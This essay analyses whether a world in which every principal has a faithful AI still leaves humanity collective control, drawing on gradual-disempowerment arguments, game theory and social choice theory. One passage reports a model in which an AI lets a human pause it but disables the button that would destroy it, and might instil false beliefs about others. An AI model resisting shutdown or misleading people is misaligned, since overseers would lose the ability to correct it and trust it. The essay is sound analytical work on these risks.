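# Why individually controlled AI need not add up to collective human control

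## Individual control, collective control and the claim that they come apart

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act in line with what some person or group wants. Most of the technical work concerns one party handing a task to one AI system. An AI's *principal* is the party it acts for, which may be a person, a firm or a government. An AI has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principal wants. A *faithful AI* has intent alignment and is also competent at serving its principal.

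Suppose this research succeeds, and every person, company, ministry and army has a faithful AI. No system deceives its owner or gathers power for itself. When asked, a bakery owner's AI lowers the bakery's costs, and a defence ministry's AI improves its radar. Each principal then has *individual control*, meaning it can set goals for its AI and rely on the AI to carry them out.

*Collective control* means that people together can set and revise goals for the course of their society and reliably reach them. A world where everyone has individual control may also have collective control, since the course of a society consists of what its members do, and in this world the members get what they ask for. But it is at least conceivable that such a world has no collective control. This report calls the possible difference between individual and collective control *the gap*.

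*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, introduced terms for the problem. It distinguished delegation by one human stakeholder to one AI system ("single/single") from delegation by many stakeholders to many systems ("multi/multi"). It predicted that the first would soon turn into the second, because outsiders will want a share in any powerful system, its makers will want to sell copies and rivals will want to build their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, then examined the problem in the economy, culture and the state. By October 2026, the problem had reached general readers through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

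The stipulated case covers little beyond the AI systems themselves. The systems may differ in strength, so a government's AI may far outclass a citizen's. Their principals may want incompatible things, and no AI has humanity as its principal. The case also counts organizations as principals. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder only if it is so well organized and internally aligned that an AI system can model it as one human, and they leave open when that condition holds. A company's faithful AI serves the company, but how far it also serves the workers, the customers or even the chief executive depends on how the company works.

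### The argument from gradual disempowerment

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over economy, state and culture through many small handovers to AI, without a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue for its possibility in six steps:

1. People live inside large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which human action shapes and which shape the human future in turn. At present these systems give people roughly what they want, but nothing about the systems guarantees this.
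2. Two things keep the systems in line. People act on them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, and this dependence gives human interests weight even when nobody presses them.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
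4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power can buy favourable regulation, which brings more economic power, so drift in one place makes drift elsewhere worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they might be unable to feed themselves.

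Much of the argument depends on the second step, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas have their own reasons to supply it, and the consumer has money to spend mainly because they can do useful work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Such an economy serves people partly because it depends on their work and spending. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented than one funded by taxes on their wages.

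The argument is conceptual, and its central premise is hard to test, as Kulveit and colleagues half concede when they remark that nobody has ever seen the dependence on humans disappear. History does offer them some support. They point out that even when economies and states produced abhorrent outcomes, they needed people, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that could not meet basic human needs. They expect AI to remove that limit, but no past economy has run without human labour, so there is no record of what happens when the limit is gone.

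None of the six steps requires an AI to disobey. Firms that keep close human oversight fall behind firms that delegate more, so firms delegate more, and each AI may be doing just what its firm asked. This is why Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient", and add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their statement is about designers, whereas the stipulated case also gives a faithful AI to the displaced worker and the ordinary voter. Whether such personal representatives would keep people's influence from shrinking is disputed.

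### What it takes to be in control

Much of the writing on "loss of control" never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person or group is in control if it can set goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are realistic and require some action to come about. It defines a goal as a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states.

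Each part of the definition excludes some cases. Humanity does not control the sunrise, even though everyone wants the sun to rise, because it would rise anyway. A person who wins a fair lottery did not control the outcome, because nobody can win one reliably. Someone who efficiently carries out goals that another person chose, and has no power to change them, meets only half of the definition, which requires setting goals as well as achieving them.

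Chin and colleagues then list four requirements, drawing on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines and organisms. One of their running examples is a delivery company.

- **Goal-setting.** The company must be able to set goals and also to replace them. If bad weather closes a road, "deliver this truckload by noon" may have to give way to another plan.
- **A working control loop.** It must sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, over and over. A company that never hears about the closed road cannot respond to it.
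- **Enough capacity.** The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for this is requisite variety: a system needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it meets. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this test, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year.
- **Aligned parts.** The drivers have goals of their own, and these must fit the company's goals at the points where they meet. A driver who wants to learn the guitar after work is no problem.

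The last two requirements are in tension. Strict rules keep the drivers doing what the company wants but leave them fewer ways to respond to unexpected events, so a company has to keep adjusting the balance between the two.

On this account, asking whether "we" are in control makes little sense unless we say who "we" are and at what level. The company can control when its parcels arrive without controlling how anyone steers. Chin and colleagues distinguish three scales. The first is an individual, who runs the whole control loop alone. The second is a coordinated group, from a small firm to a nation-state or even the international system, whose members set goals of their own. The third is humanity, which they hold differs in kind as well as in size because it has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop.

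They nevertheless think that humanity sometimes runs such a loop. Their example is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning because of CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals; governments agreed on a ban and put it into effect; and the layer began slowly to recover. That is sensing, deciding and acting at the scale of the planet. It is one episode with one fairly clear goal, so it shows that the thing can happen and not much about how often. (Whether humanity is the sort of thing that can have goals at all is a further dispute.)

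The stipulated case goes a long way towards meeting these requirements for an individual or a firm, because a faithful AI can watch more, decide faster and act in more ways than its principal could alone. The gain for humanity is less obvious, since an AI that fits its principal's goals perfectly may fit other people's goals badly. Chin and colleagues' framework does not settle whether humanity gains, because it mostly analyses one entity facing an environment. They leave for further work the case where the environment is full of other entities that react to what the first one does, which is the situation when everybody has a faithful AI.

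### Good outcomes, equal power and control over AI

People often run collective control together with three other things that are also worth wanting.

Collective control is different from a good outcome. A benevolent guardian, human or artificial, could keep everyone fed, healthy and at peace without anyone being able to overrule it. People might live very well, but they would not be setting the goals, and if they came to want something different they could do nothing about it. People who fully control their society can also steer it somewhere terrible. Some of the literature makes this distinction easy to miss. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, call an economy or state "aligned" if it satisfies what humans want, and a system could do that without humans being able to redirect it.

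Delegation itself is not the problem with the guardian. The short sceptical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome and could also increase "our effective control" of the situation. The first claim is about outcomes and could be true under the guardian. The claim about control is plausible as long as people can still change the goals and take the decisions back. Chin and colleagues compare this to the way a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without commanding any single sheep.

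Collective control is also different from equal power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach holds this power with the players' consent and uses it for their benefit, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. A society can likewise give some offices far more power than others and still steer itself through them. Perfect equality would not be enough either, because people with identical wealth, votes and AI systems may still have no way of reaching a collective decision.

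The third confusion is between collective human control and control over AI systems themselves. Chin and colleagues note that most definitions of AI loss of control describe an AI escaping human oversight, and that many writers assume this is the same as humans losing control of the world. In the stipulated case, every AI is under someone's control, but whether humans collectively have control is still an open question. In one of their examples, AI can swamp a court with more fake evidence than it can handle, because such evidence is now easy to generate and hard to check. The court loses control of its work even though no AI has gained control over the court, and this can happen without any AI disobeying its user.

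### Power for a few, or influence for nobody

"Humanity loses control" can mean either that some people gain power over the rest or that everyone loses influence at once and no human gains it.

Bales uses three terms that help distinguish these. He developed them for takeover scenarios, in which AI systems seize power, but they apply more widely. *Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes food, shelter, social ties and some meaning. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization. Bales points out that if a single human dictator decided everything on a whim, humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be deciding. Everyone else would plausibly be dominated, though.

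So a dictator with a faithful AI could rule a world in which humans remain in charge only in the minimal sense that one of them holds power. Collective control also requires people to set the course together. A writer in this debate who predicts that "humans" will keep power may mean only a handful of people.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economic discussion has focused on power concentrating in a small group of people, and they call for more attention to the possibility that AI systems gain power at the expense of humans generally. They distinguish two forms of this. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but their share of economic influence shrinks and most activity comes to serve AI operations. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In Bales's terms,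 relative disempowerment moves towards disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation.

Chin and colleagues argue that control is not zero-sum, so several parties can lose it together without any other person or AI gaining it. They cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A fault at one of those suppliers could disable many firms on the same day without giving them or the supplier more control.

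### The two positions

One side holds that collective control is separate from individual control and needs its own mechanisms. Each principal responds to local pressures, and a faithful AI lets it respond faster, so the combined result may be something that none of them chose. Critch and Krueger present this as the pessimistic view and compare it with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from competing firms' trading algorithms. They also ask what would happen if, ten years from now, half of all humans could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power, and a sudden spread of powerful obedient AI could destabilize the world in a similar way. The blogger thezvi goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expecting disempowerment by default even if researchers align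 AI to its user and developer, because people will voluntarily give AI more and more power. On this view, the institutions and technical methods for collective control must be ready before the world urgently needs them.

The other side holds that faithful AI would largely close the gap between individual and collective control. People and governments do not want to lose their influence, and each would have a capable adviser to warn of the danger, manage their assets and help them reach agreements with others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better on all these counts. It also suggests that people might be able to deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might become apparent only when it was too late to respond. Critch and Krueger give precedents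 for optimism as well as pessimism. On the optimistic side, governments concluded the Montreal Protocol against CFCs in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has long governed the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code", without a formal hierarchy. People managed this without AI advisers, and those on this side see no reason to expect them to do worse with a faithful AI each. They worry more about AI that is not faithful and about small groups that would use faithful AI to take power from everyone else.

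## Why control by each does not entail control by all

One argument that faithful AI would keep humanity in charge is very short:

1. A human principal controls each AI system.
2. Humanity consists of these principals.
3. So humanity controls what AI does to the world.

Even if both premises are true, and setting aside that some principals are organizations, the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument goes from a claim about each member of a group to a claim about the group, which logicians call the *fallacy of composition* when nothing further supports it.

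What is true of each part is sometimes true of the whole. If every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red. But a wall of sturdy bricks can still fall over if someone stacks them badly. The wall's colour doesn't depend on how the bricks are arranged, but its stability does. Control is more like stability, because what a group brings about depends on how its members' choices combine.

Ordinary language hides the difference, because a sentence about "the prisoners" can be about each of them (the *distributive* sense) or about all of them together (the *collective* sense). Schmidt, in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, discusses an example of this from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Ten people sit in a locked room with one heavy key. Whoever carries the key to the door can leave, but the door then shuts for good on the other nine. Nobody leaves, so each of the ten remains free to go, but they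 are not free to go as a group. Cohen thought that workers under capitalism were in a similar position, since each might be able to leave the working class although they could not all do so. Ehring (1989), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, summarizes Cohen's view as the claim that workers need not be coerced in the distributive sense but are coerced in the collective sense.

"Humans control AI" has the same two readings. It can mean that every AI has a human who controls it, which is true in the stipulated case, or that humans together decide the combined effect of all AI systems on the world.

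### Two switches and one lamp

Anna and Ben sit in separate rooms, each with a switch for the same lamp. The lamp is on if the switches are in different positions and off if they are in the same position.

| | Ben up | Ben down |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna up** | off | on |
| **Anna down** | on | off |

Anna has complete control of her switch but none over the lamp, because whichever position she picks, Ben's choice still decides whether the lamp is lit. The same is true for Ben. A better switch would not help Anna, and neither would an AI that flipped it exactly as she asked. Together they could control the lamp, for instance by agreeing that Anna sets her switch up and Ben sets his down. If they can't talk and each picks a position at random, the lamp is lit only half the time, even when both want it on.

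Now suppose that Anna can see Ben's switch and moves after him. She then controls the lamp alone. Ben's switch still works, so someone inspecting the switches would find nothing changed. A principal whose AI watches and reacts faster than everyone else's might gain the same kind of advantage without any AI disobeying anyone.

The lamp is a deliberately extreme case, since any change by one person always reverses the result. Much of what people ask of AI is different. For example, a bakery that uses AI to lower its costs mostly affects itself. The lamp shows only that control by each can exist without control by all. How often real situations resemble it is an empirical question.

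### What a group can guarantee

Game theory can describe the power of a group exactly. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) starts from a defect in simpler models, which list what each agent can bring about as if it acted alone. If one agent can bring about one state and a second agent can bring about another, such a list doesn't determine what happens when both act at once. Pauly therefore assigns a result to every combination of actions.

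A *coalition* is any set of players. A coalition $C$ is *effective* for a set of outcomes $X$ if it can guarantee an outcome in $X$, meaning that its members have a joint strategy $\sigma_C$ such that, for every strategy $\tau$ of the players outside $C$, the outcome $o(\sigma_C, \tau)$ is in $X$. The idea is older than Pauly's logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) traces it to Moulin and Peleg's 1982 work on voting in committees, and recent research such as *Beyond Ability* (2026) still builds on it.

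In the lamp example, Anna is effective only for the set {on, off}. This gives her no power, because the lamp must be either on or off. The pair is effective for {on} and also for {off}.

We can't work out a group's power from a complete list of what each member can guarantee. Suppose we rewire the lamp so that it lights only when both switches are up. Each person can now guarantee darkness, but only the two together can guarantee light. If we then take out the bulb, the list of what each person can guarantee stays the same, but the pair can no longer light the lamp.

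There is also a limit on how much control individuals can have over a shared outcome. Suppose that for every outcome the group could produce, some single person can guarantee it. If Anna could guarantee one outcome and Ben a different one, they could both act at the same time, and two incompatible outcomes would have to occur together. So one person must be able to guarantee every outcome, which makes that person a dictator. A group without a dictator can therefore produce some outcomes that no single member can guarantee, however good each member's AI is.

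Effectiveness is a demanding standard for a coalition smaller than all of humanity, because the coalition must be able to guarantee an outcome whatever outsiders do. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders, so (leaving chance aside) it is effective for anything that some combination of people's choices would produce. In that sense humanity has always controlled whether there is war, because there has always been a combination of choices in which nobody attacks. That is much weaker than what people usually mean by control. *Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (2001) treats a related assumption as often reasonable, namely that a group may gain power as it grows and does not lose any. This makes sense for guarantees on paper, but in practice large groups often find it harder to agree on anything.

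Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, use a stricter test. A team is jointly able to reach a goal if its members know enough to get there, despite what they don't know about the world or about each other. The existence of a working plan isn't enough, because there may be several incompatible plans and the members may pick different ones. The original lamp has two plans for light (Anna up and Ben down, or the reverse), and if Anna follows one while Ben follows the other, the lamp is off. The rewired lamp has only one, so two people who know the wiring and both want light can get it without communicating. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017) covers such situations, where the uncertainty comes from other people acting at the same time.

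Faithful AI should help a good deal with this problem, because Anna's AI could message Ben's and the two could agree on a plan instantly. But if Anna wants light and Ben wants darkness, communication doesn't settle whose wish should win. It also doesn't give either person a reason to keep an agreement they would gain by breaking.

### Groups that steer while their members can't

Collective control can also exist with very little individual control. Imagine a village with a single AI that takes instructions only from the village assembly. No villager can direct it, even to dig a flower bed. The assembly sets its goals, looks at the results and changes the goals when people are unhappy with them. The villagers control the course of their village together, although as individuals they control almost nothing the AI does. (Many people would hate to live there, which is a reason to want both kinds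 of control.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a real case with some of the same features. From 1958 to 1973, the Council of the European Economic Community voted under these weights:

| Country | Votes |
|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 4 each |
| Belgium, the Netherlands | 2 each |
| Luxembourg | 1 |

A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. No country alone could force or block any result. Even without France, the other five had 13 votes. But any coalition with 12 votes could decide the matter, so the six countries together could adopt a policy and later replace it.

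Luxembourg could vote exactly as it liked on Commission proposals, but its vote could never make a difference. All the other countries had an even number of votes, so a coalition without Luxembourg that fell short of the required 12 had at most 10, and Luxembourg's single vote brought it only to 11. Other acts also required the support of at least four countries, and there Luxembourg could matter, for example by joining the three large ones. Luxembourg fully controlled its own vote in both cases, and only the rule for combining votes differed.

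### Four premises that would repair the argument

The short argument at the start of this section is incomplete, and we can try to complete it. A *bridge premise* is a further assumption that helps to get from individual control to collective control. Four of them together would do the job:

1. **Harmless interactions.** What principals do through their AI systems causes no serious unpriced harm to others. An *externality* is an effect of a choice on people who had no part in it, when nobody prices their loss or gain. If harmful externalities are large, everyone may get what they asked for and also a great deal that nobody asked for.
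2. **Lasting influence.** People across society keep their share of influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over more of the work. Someone whose AI is perfectly obedient but who has no money, no bargaining power and no effective vote is in Luxembourg's position.
3. **A common will.** People who disagree can still arrive at goals for their society, and can change those goals later. Chin and colleagues count a group's inability to "come together" to choose goals among the ways of losing control.
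4. **Shared knowledge and joint action.** People can find out what all the AI systems are doing to their society in total, and they can act on it together in time.

The fourth premise requires more than accurate reports from each AI to its principal. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, discusses a study of predictive policing in which software sends police to the districts with the most recorded crime. Police then record more crime in those districts, so the software sends still more police there. This feedback can escalate even if police record crime accurately wherever they are, and the accurate reports then add up to an increasingly distorted picture of crime across the city.

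If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows fairly directly. People can settle on a goal, see how things stand and act together, they have enough influence for their actions to matter, and the side effects of their separate projects don't undo the result. It is partly fair to object that adding a common will and joint action comes close to assuming the answer, since they are most of what collective control means. The list is still useful because it splits a vague question into narrower ones, and evidence can bear on each separately.

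The premises are not all equally necessary. A strong common will and effective joint action can make up for harmful interactions, as they did when governments acted together to protect the ozone layer. But harmless interactions cannot make up for the lack of any means of acting together. Life might still go well, but people would not collectively control its course.

Großmann argues that "alignment does not compose." For a system's alignment to be enough to justify deploying it, he says, the system would have to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If we need a separate notion of alignment for the group, then aligning each system does not guarantee that the group is aligned. He cites experiments in which groups of AI agents went wrong together, but grants that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

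His argument supports the claim that we need a further check, but we can't infer the result of that check from it. An engineer who has tested every bolt still has to test the bridge, though most bridges pass. Similarly, the short argument's failure to prove that humanity would be in control is not evidence that humanity would not be. Someone who thinks faithful AI would largely close the gap can accept the points about lamps and coalitions and still argue that the four premises are likely to hold, perhaps because AI advisers would make them easier to satisfy. They would have to argue this from facts about economies, states and people, because the definition of faithful AI doesn't cover whether the premises hold.

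### Measuring human power one person at a time

Another approach is to measure each person's power and combine the results. If that worked, we could track humanity's control over AI without asking what humanity can do as a group.

Schmidt defends this way of counting for freedom. His view, which he calls Individualism, is that a society's freedom is the aggregate of its members' freedom. He argues that this is simpler than adding separate group freedoms and that freedom matters because it matters to individuals. He cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that switching from individual to collective freedom could be used to justify limiting a person's freedom in the name of their "real freedom". He also raises a *selection problem*. Everyone belongs to countless groups, such as the people who share their surname, and it's hard to say which groups' freedom should count.

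The locked room seems to be a problem for this view because each of the ten prisoners can leave, so a simple count gives the same total as for a room that everyone can walk out of one after another. Schmidt replies by measuring each person's freedom using the republican theory, on which someone is less free if another person has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Any prisoner can trap the other nine, so all ten are less free than they would be in the open room, and the total is lower, as it should be. Schmidt rejects the simpler solution of counting people as free to do something only if they could all do it at the same time. A telephone network can't carry everyone's calls at once, but we don't usually think this makes its subscribers unfree.

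So a person-by-person measure can capture much of how people depend on each other, if it covers more than their separate options. But Schmidt's reasons are about which freedom is valuable, and they don't show that a measure of each person's freedom also measures what the group can do. If it matters to individuals that their society can change course, we still need to find out whether it can.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, apply the person-by-person approach directly to AI. They design a goal for a single AI system that deals with many people. The AI tries to preserve and widen the range of things people could get if they wanted them, rather than learn what they actually want.

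The calculation starts with one person $h$ and one possible goal $g$, where a goal is a set of states of the world. The person's capability $C_h^g$ is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay, given how other people and the AI are likely to behave. The person's power is then

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g (C_h^g)^{\zeta}.$$

The parameter $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With $\zeta = 2$, one assured goal contributes 1 to the sum and two goals with even chances contribute only ¼ each, so the formula favours reliability. Someone who can choose among $k$ assured goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The power of the whole population at a given moment is

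$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. If $\xi = 3$, for example, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 is a loss that no gain to seven others, who also start at 1 bit, can make up for. Further formulas extend the measure over time and uncertain futures.

Under this measure, a person's capability depends on what other people are likely to do, so Anna and Ben both score badly on the lamp however good their switches are. The measure would also fall if people gradually lost the ability to get what they might want, even if every AI stayed obedient, and it would fall most sharply if the losses hit people who already had little power.

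$P$ also does not show whether people could gain control by communicating. Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom, also named Individualism, under which $P$ depends only on the individual scores. Suppose Anna and Ben can't communicate and each is equally likely to choose either position. Each then has an even chance of light or darkness, both with their original lamp and with one that comes on or stays off at random. Their individual scores are therefore the same for both lamps, and so is the total. But if they could communicate, they could control the original lamp, while the random one would remain outside their control.

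The measure also counts goals regardless of their content. A person who can reach any of 1,000 private goals for certain has about 10 bits of power. Adding one more assured goal, such as stopping a war, adds roughly a thousandth of a bit. This figure depends heavily on how the designer lists goals, and would be larger if each goal combined private and public outcomes. People could therefore score well because they have many choices in their own lives, while having almost no say in their society's direction.

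In a simplified model with one human, Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would usually let the human pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because losing its help for good would reduce the human's power. They also conjecture that it might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. Both behaviours raise the power score, but people are less able to control their society together if they can't permanently get rid of a system or if it misleads them about each other.

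Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead measure the power of groups to reach collective goals and build the total from that. Schmidt's selection problem then returns, since even ten people can form 1,023 different groups. That problem is less serious for collective control, where the group of interest is everyone in a society or everyone alive. A harder problem is that the measure would need a list of that group's goals and a model of how its members would pursue them together, and it is disputed whether humanity has any collective goals.

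## Whether humanity can hold and pursue goals as a group

People who each have clear wishes can still have no clear wish as a group, even if each has an AI that represents those wishes faithfully. Yet the premise that humanity has a common will is perhaps the easiest of the four bridge premises to take for granted. The demand that "humanity should decide how much to hand over to AI" sounds sensible, and it assumes that humanity can decide as a group. That assumption is not unreasonable, since committees and countries decide things all the time.

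### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose three voting blocs of equal size must choose how far their country should delegate the running of its power grid to AI. They can delegate all of it, part of it or none of it, and they rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1** | full | partial | none |
| **Bloc 2** | partial | none | full |
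| **Bloc 3** | none | full | partial |

Bloc 3 would rather keep AI out, but it thinks a shared grid is the most dangerous option because human operators and AI would interfere with each other. None of the three rankings is irrational.

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer full delegation to partial, blocs 1 and 2 prefer partial delegation to none, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer none to full. So whichever option the country picks, two-thirds of its voters would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

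The country can still hold a vote, for instance by putting two options against each other and then the winner against the third. But if it starts with full against partial delegation, no delegation wins in the end. If it starts with partial against none, full delegation wins, and if it starts with none against full, partial delegation wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome without changing anybody's mind. More accurate votes wouldn't help, because the votes that produce the cycle are already accurate.

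The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have (*unrestricted domain*).
- It always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle (*social ordering*).
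- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too (*weak Pareto*).
- There is nobody whose preferences the group ranking must always follow (*non-dictatorship*).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. The result surprised people because each condition looks mild.

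The practical meaning of Arrow's theorem is less clear. The theorem concerns procedures that must handle every possible combination of rankings, so it doesn't show that any actual society's preferences cycle, or how often. It also doesn't rule out choosing between two options by majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow to have proved that populist democracy is impossible, while the economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone carry too little information for good collective choices.

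Sen's reading leaves more room for solutions. One is to drop the independence condition, which is stronger than it seems. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have required the group's ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore where voters placed Ralph Nader, although he was on the ballot. Without this condition, a group can use the Borda count, which gives options points for their positions in each voter's ranking. But voters can then help their favourite by dishonestly ranking its main rival last, and a capable AI adviser would presumably spot every chance to do so.

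Another solution is to count how strongly people feel. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up the feelings of different people, and many economists have since tried to relax that assumption. An AI that knew its principal well might give a better estimate of how strongly they feel than a ballot provides. But because the AI serves its principal, it also has a reason to exaggerate.

Giving everybody one shared AI would not avoid the difficulty, because its builders would still have to combine people's preferences. Großmann cites research showing that standard methods of combining preferences in training can violate basic consistency conditions. He considers the reply that developers should align AI with principles from a fair process instead of looking for one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible, but people would then have to define a fair process.

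### Accepting the grounds and rejecting the conclusion

A group that pursues goals also needs consistent beliefs. Suppose the blocs have agreed to delegate the grid if and only if delegation is safe and reversible. They then vote on whether delegation is safe, whether it is reversible, and whether to delegate.

| | Is it safe? | Is it reversible? | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1** | yes | yes | yes |
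| **Bloc 2** | yes | no | no |
| **Bloc 3** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Every bloc applies the agreed rule correctly, but the assembly as a whole votes that delegation is safe, that it is reversible, and that it should not happen. An AI that served the assembly would have inconsistent instructions, and it couldn't determine which of the three votes to disregard just by being faithful.

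Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the *discursive dilemma* and prove that it extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that accepts every combination of rational individual opinions, gives each person's opinion the same weight and treats every proposition in the same way. No such procedure always produces results that are complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

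The grid vote illustrates the proof. Three propositions have exactly two supporters each: "delegation is safe", "delegation is reversible" and "we should not delegate". A procedure that treats all people alike and all propositions alike must give all three the same verdict. If the assembly accepts all three, it contradicts its rule, which is to delegate if and only if both grounds hold. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that delegation is unsafe and irreversible and that the assembly should delegate, which also contradicts the rule.

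List and Pettit describe six ways out, four of them practical. Each gives up something that the theorem asks for.

| Way out | What happens in the grid vote | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the grounds only and derive the conclusion | The assembly delegates | Two blocs out of three oppose the result |
| Let an authority settle the matter | An official imposes one consistent set of answers | People no longer have an equal say |
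| Require a large majority | The assembly accepts none of the propositions | Questions stay open |
| Bring opinions closer together | If bloc 3 also came to doubt reversibility, the majority would answer yes, no and no | It works only if opinions do converge |

Voting on the grounds can produce a decision that nobody wants. In one of List and Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss is bearable. Each ground gets two votes out of three, yet every worker rejects one ground and so opposes giving up the rise. People may also disagree about which propositions are the grounds. Someone who is sure that the country shouldn't delegate could treat that as a ground and conclude that delegation must be unsafe or irreversible.

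An authority need not be a dictator. List and Pettit compare it to company directors, whose decisions shareholders can challenge and overturn.

Under the large-majority rule, the required level of agreement rises with the number of connected questions. For $k$ questions, a proposition needs the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the voters to guarantee consistency, which is more than two-thirds for three questions and more than nine-tenths for ten. A group that can't reach the threshold makes no decision, but this still has consequences. If firms may delegate to AI until the group objects, an undecided group in effect allows them to.

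Convergence doesn't require people to agree on everything. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the paradox disappears under *unidimensional alignment*, which means we can line people up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent because that person's answers are.

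The two remaining ways to avoid the problem are to accept contradictions or to refuse to draw the consequences of what the group has accepted. List and Pettit reject both because a group that did either could hardly use its judgments to guide action.

These results don't rule out a common will. Courts, parties and companies deal with the dilemma every day. But a group can't derive its will neutrally from its members' opinions. It has to adopt a procedure, and every procedure overrides somebody or leaves something undecided. A faithful AI can tell its principal what they would lose under each procedure, but the blocs must still adopt one together.

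### Which groups are agents

A *group agent* is a group organized so that it forms and acts on reasonably consistent beliefs and goals of its own. Building on his work with Pettit, List (2021) gives three conditions for agency in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings based on both. In a company, official forecasts might play the first role and a business plan the second.

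List argues that if we can't make sense of a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. On this view, talk of a group's beliefs and goals need not be only a metaphor for what its managers believe and want. Economists model firms as agents that seek profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. Pedestrians on a street don't meet this test, and neither do villagers who merely cooperate to provide something for everyone, since on List's view the agents there are still the individual villagers. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent.

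States fairly easily qualify as groups that can hold and pursue goals, because they have ministries that gather information, governments that set aims and officials who carry them out. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) lists governments among List and Pettit's examples of group agents, along with companies, trade unions and churches.

Cupać (2025), in *Are international organizations agents in their own right?*, argues that the United Nations Security Council is an agent. The argument uses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that people form a collective agent when they jointly commit to act as one body, whatever each privately prefers. Council resolutions always name the Council as the one that decides, warns or condemns. In 2,431 resolutions, Cupać found 146 different opening verbs of this kind, including some that attribute shock and outrage to the Council.

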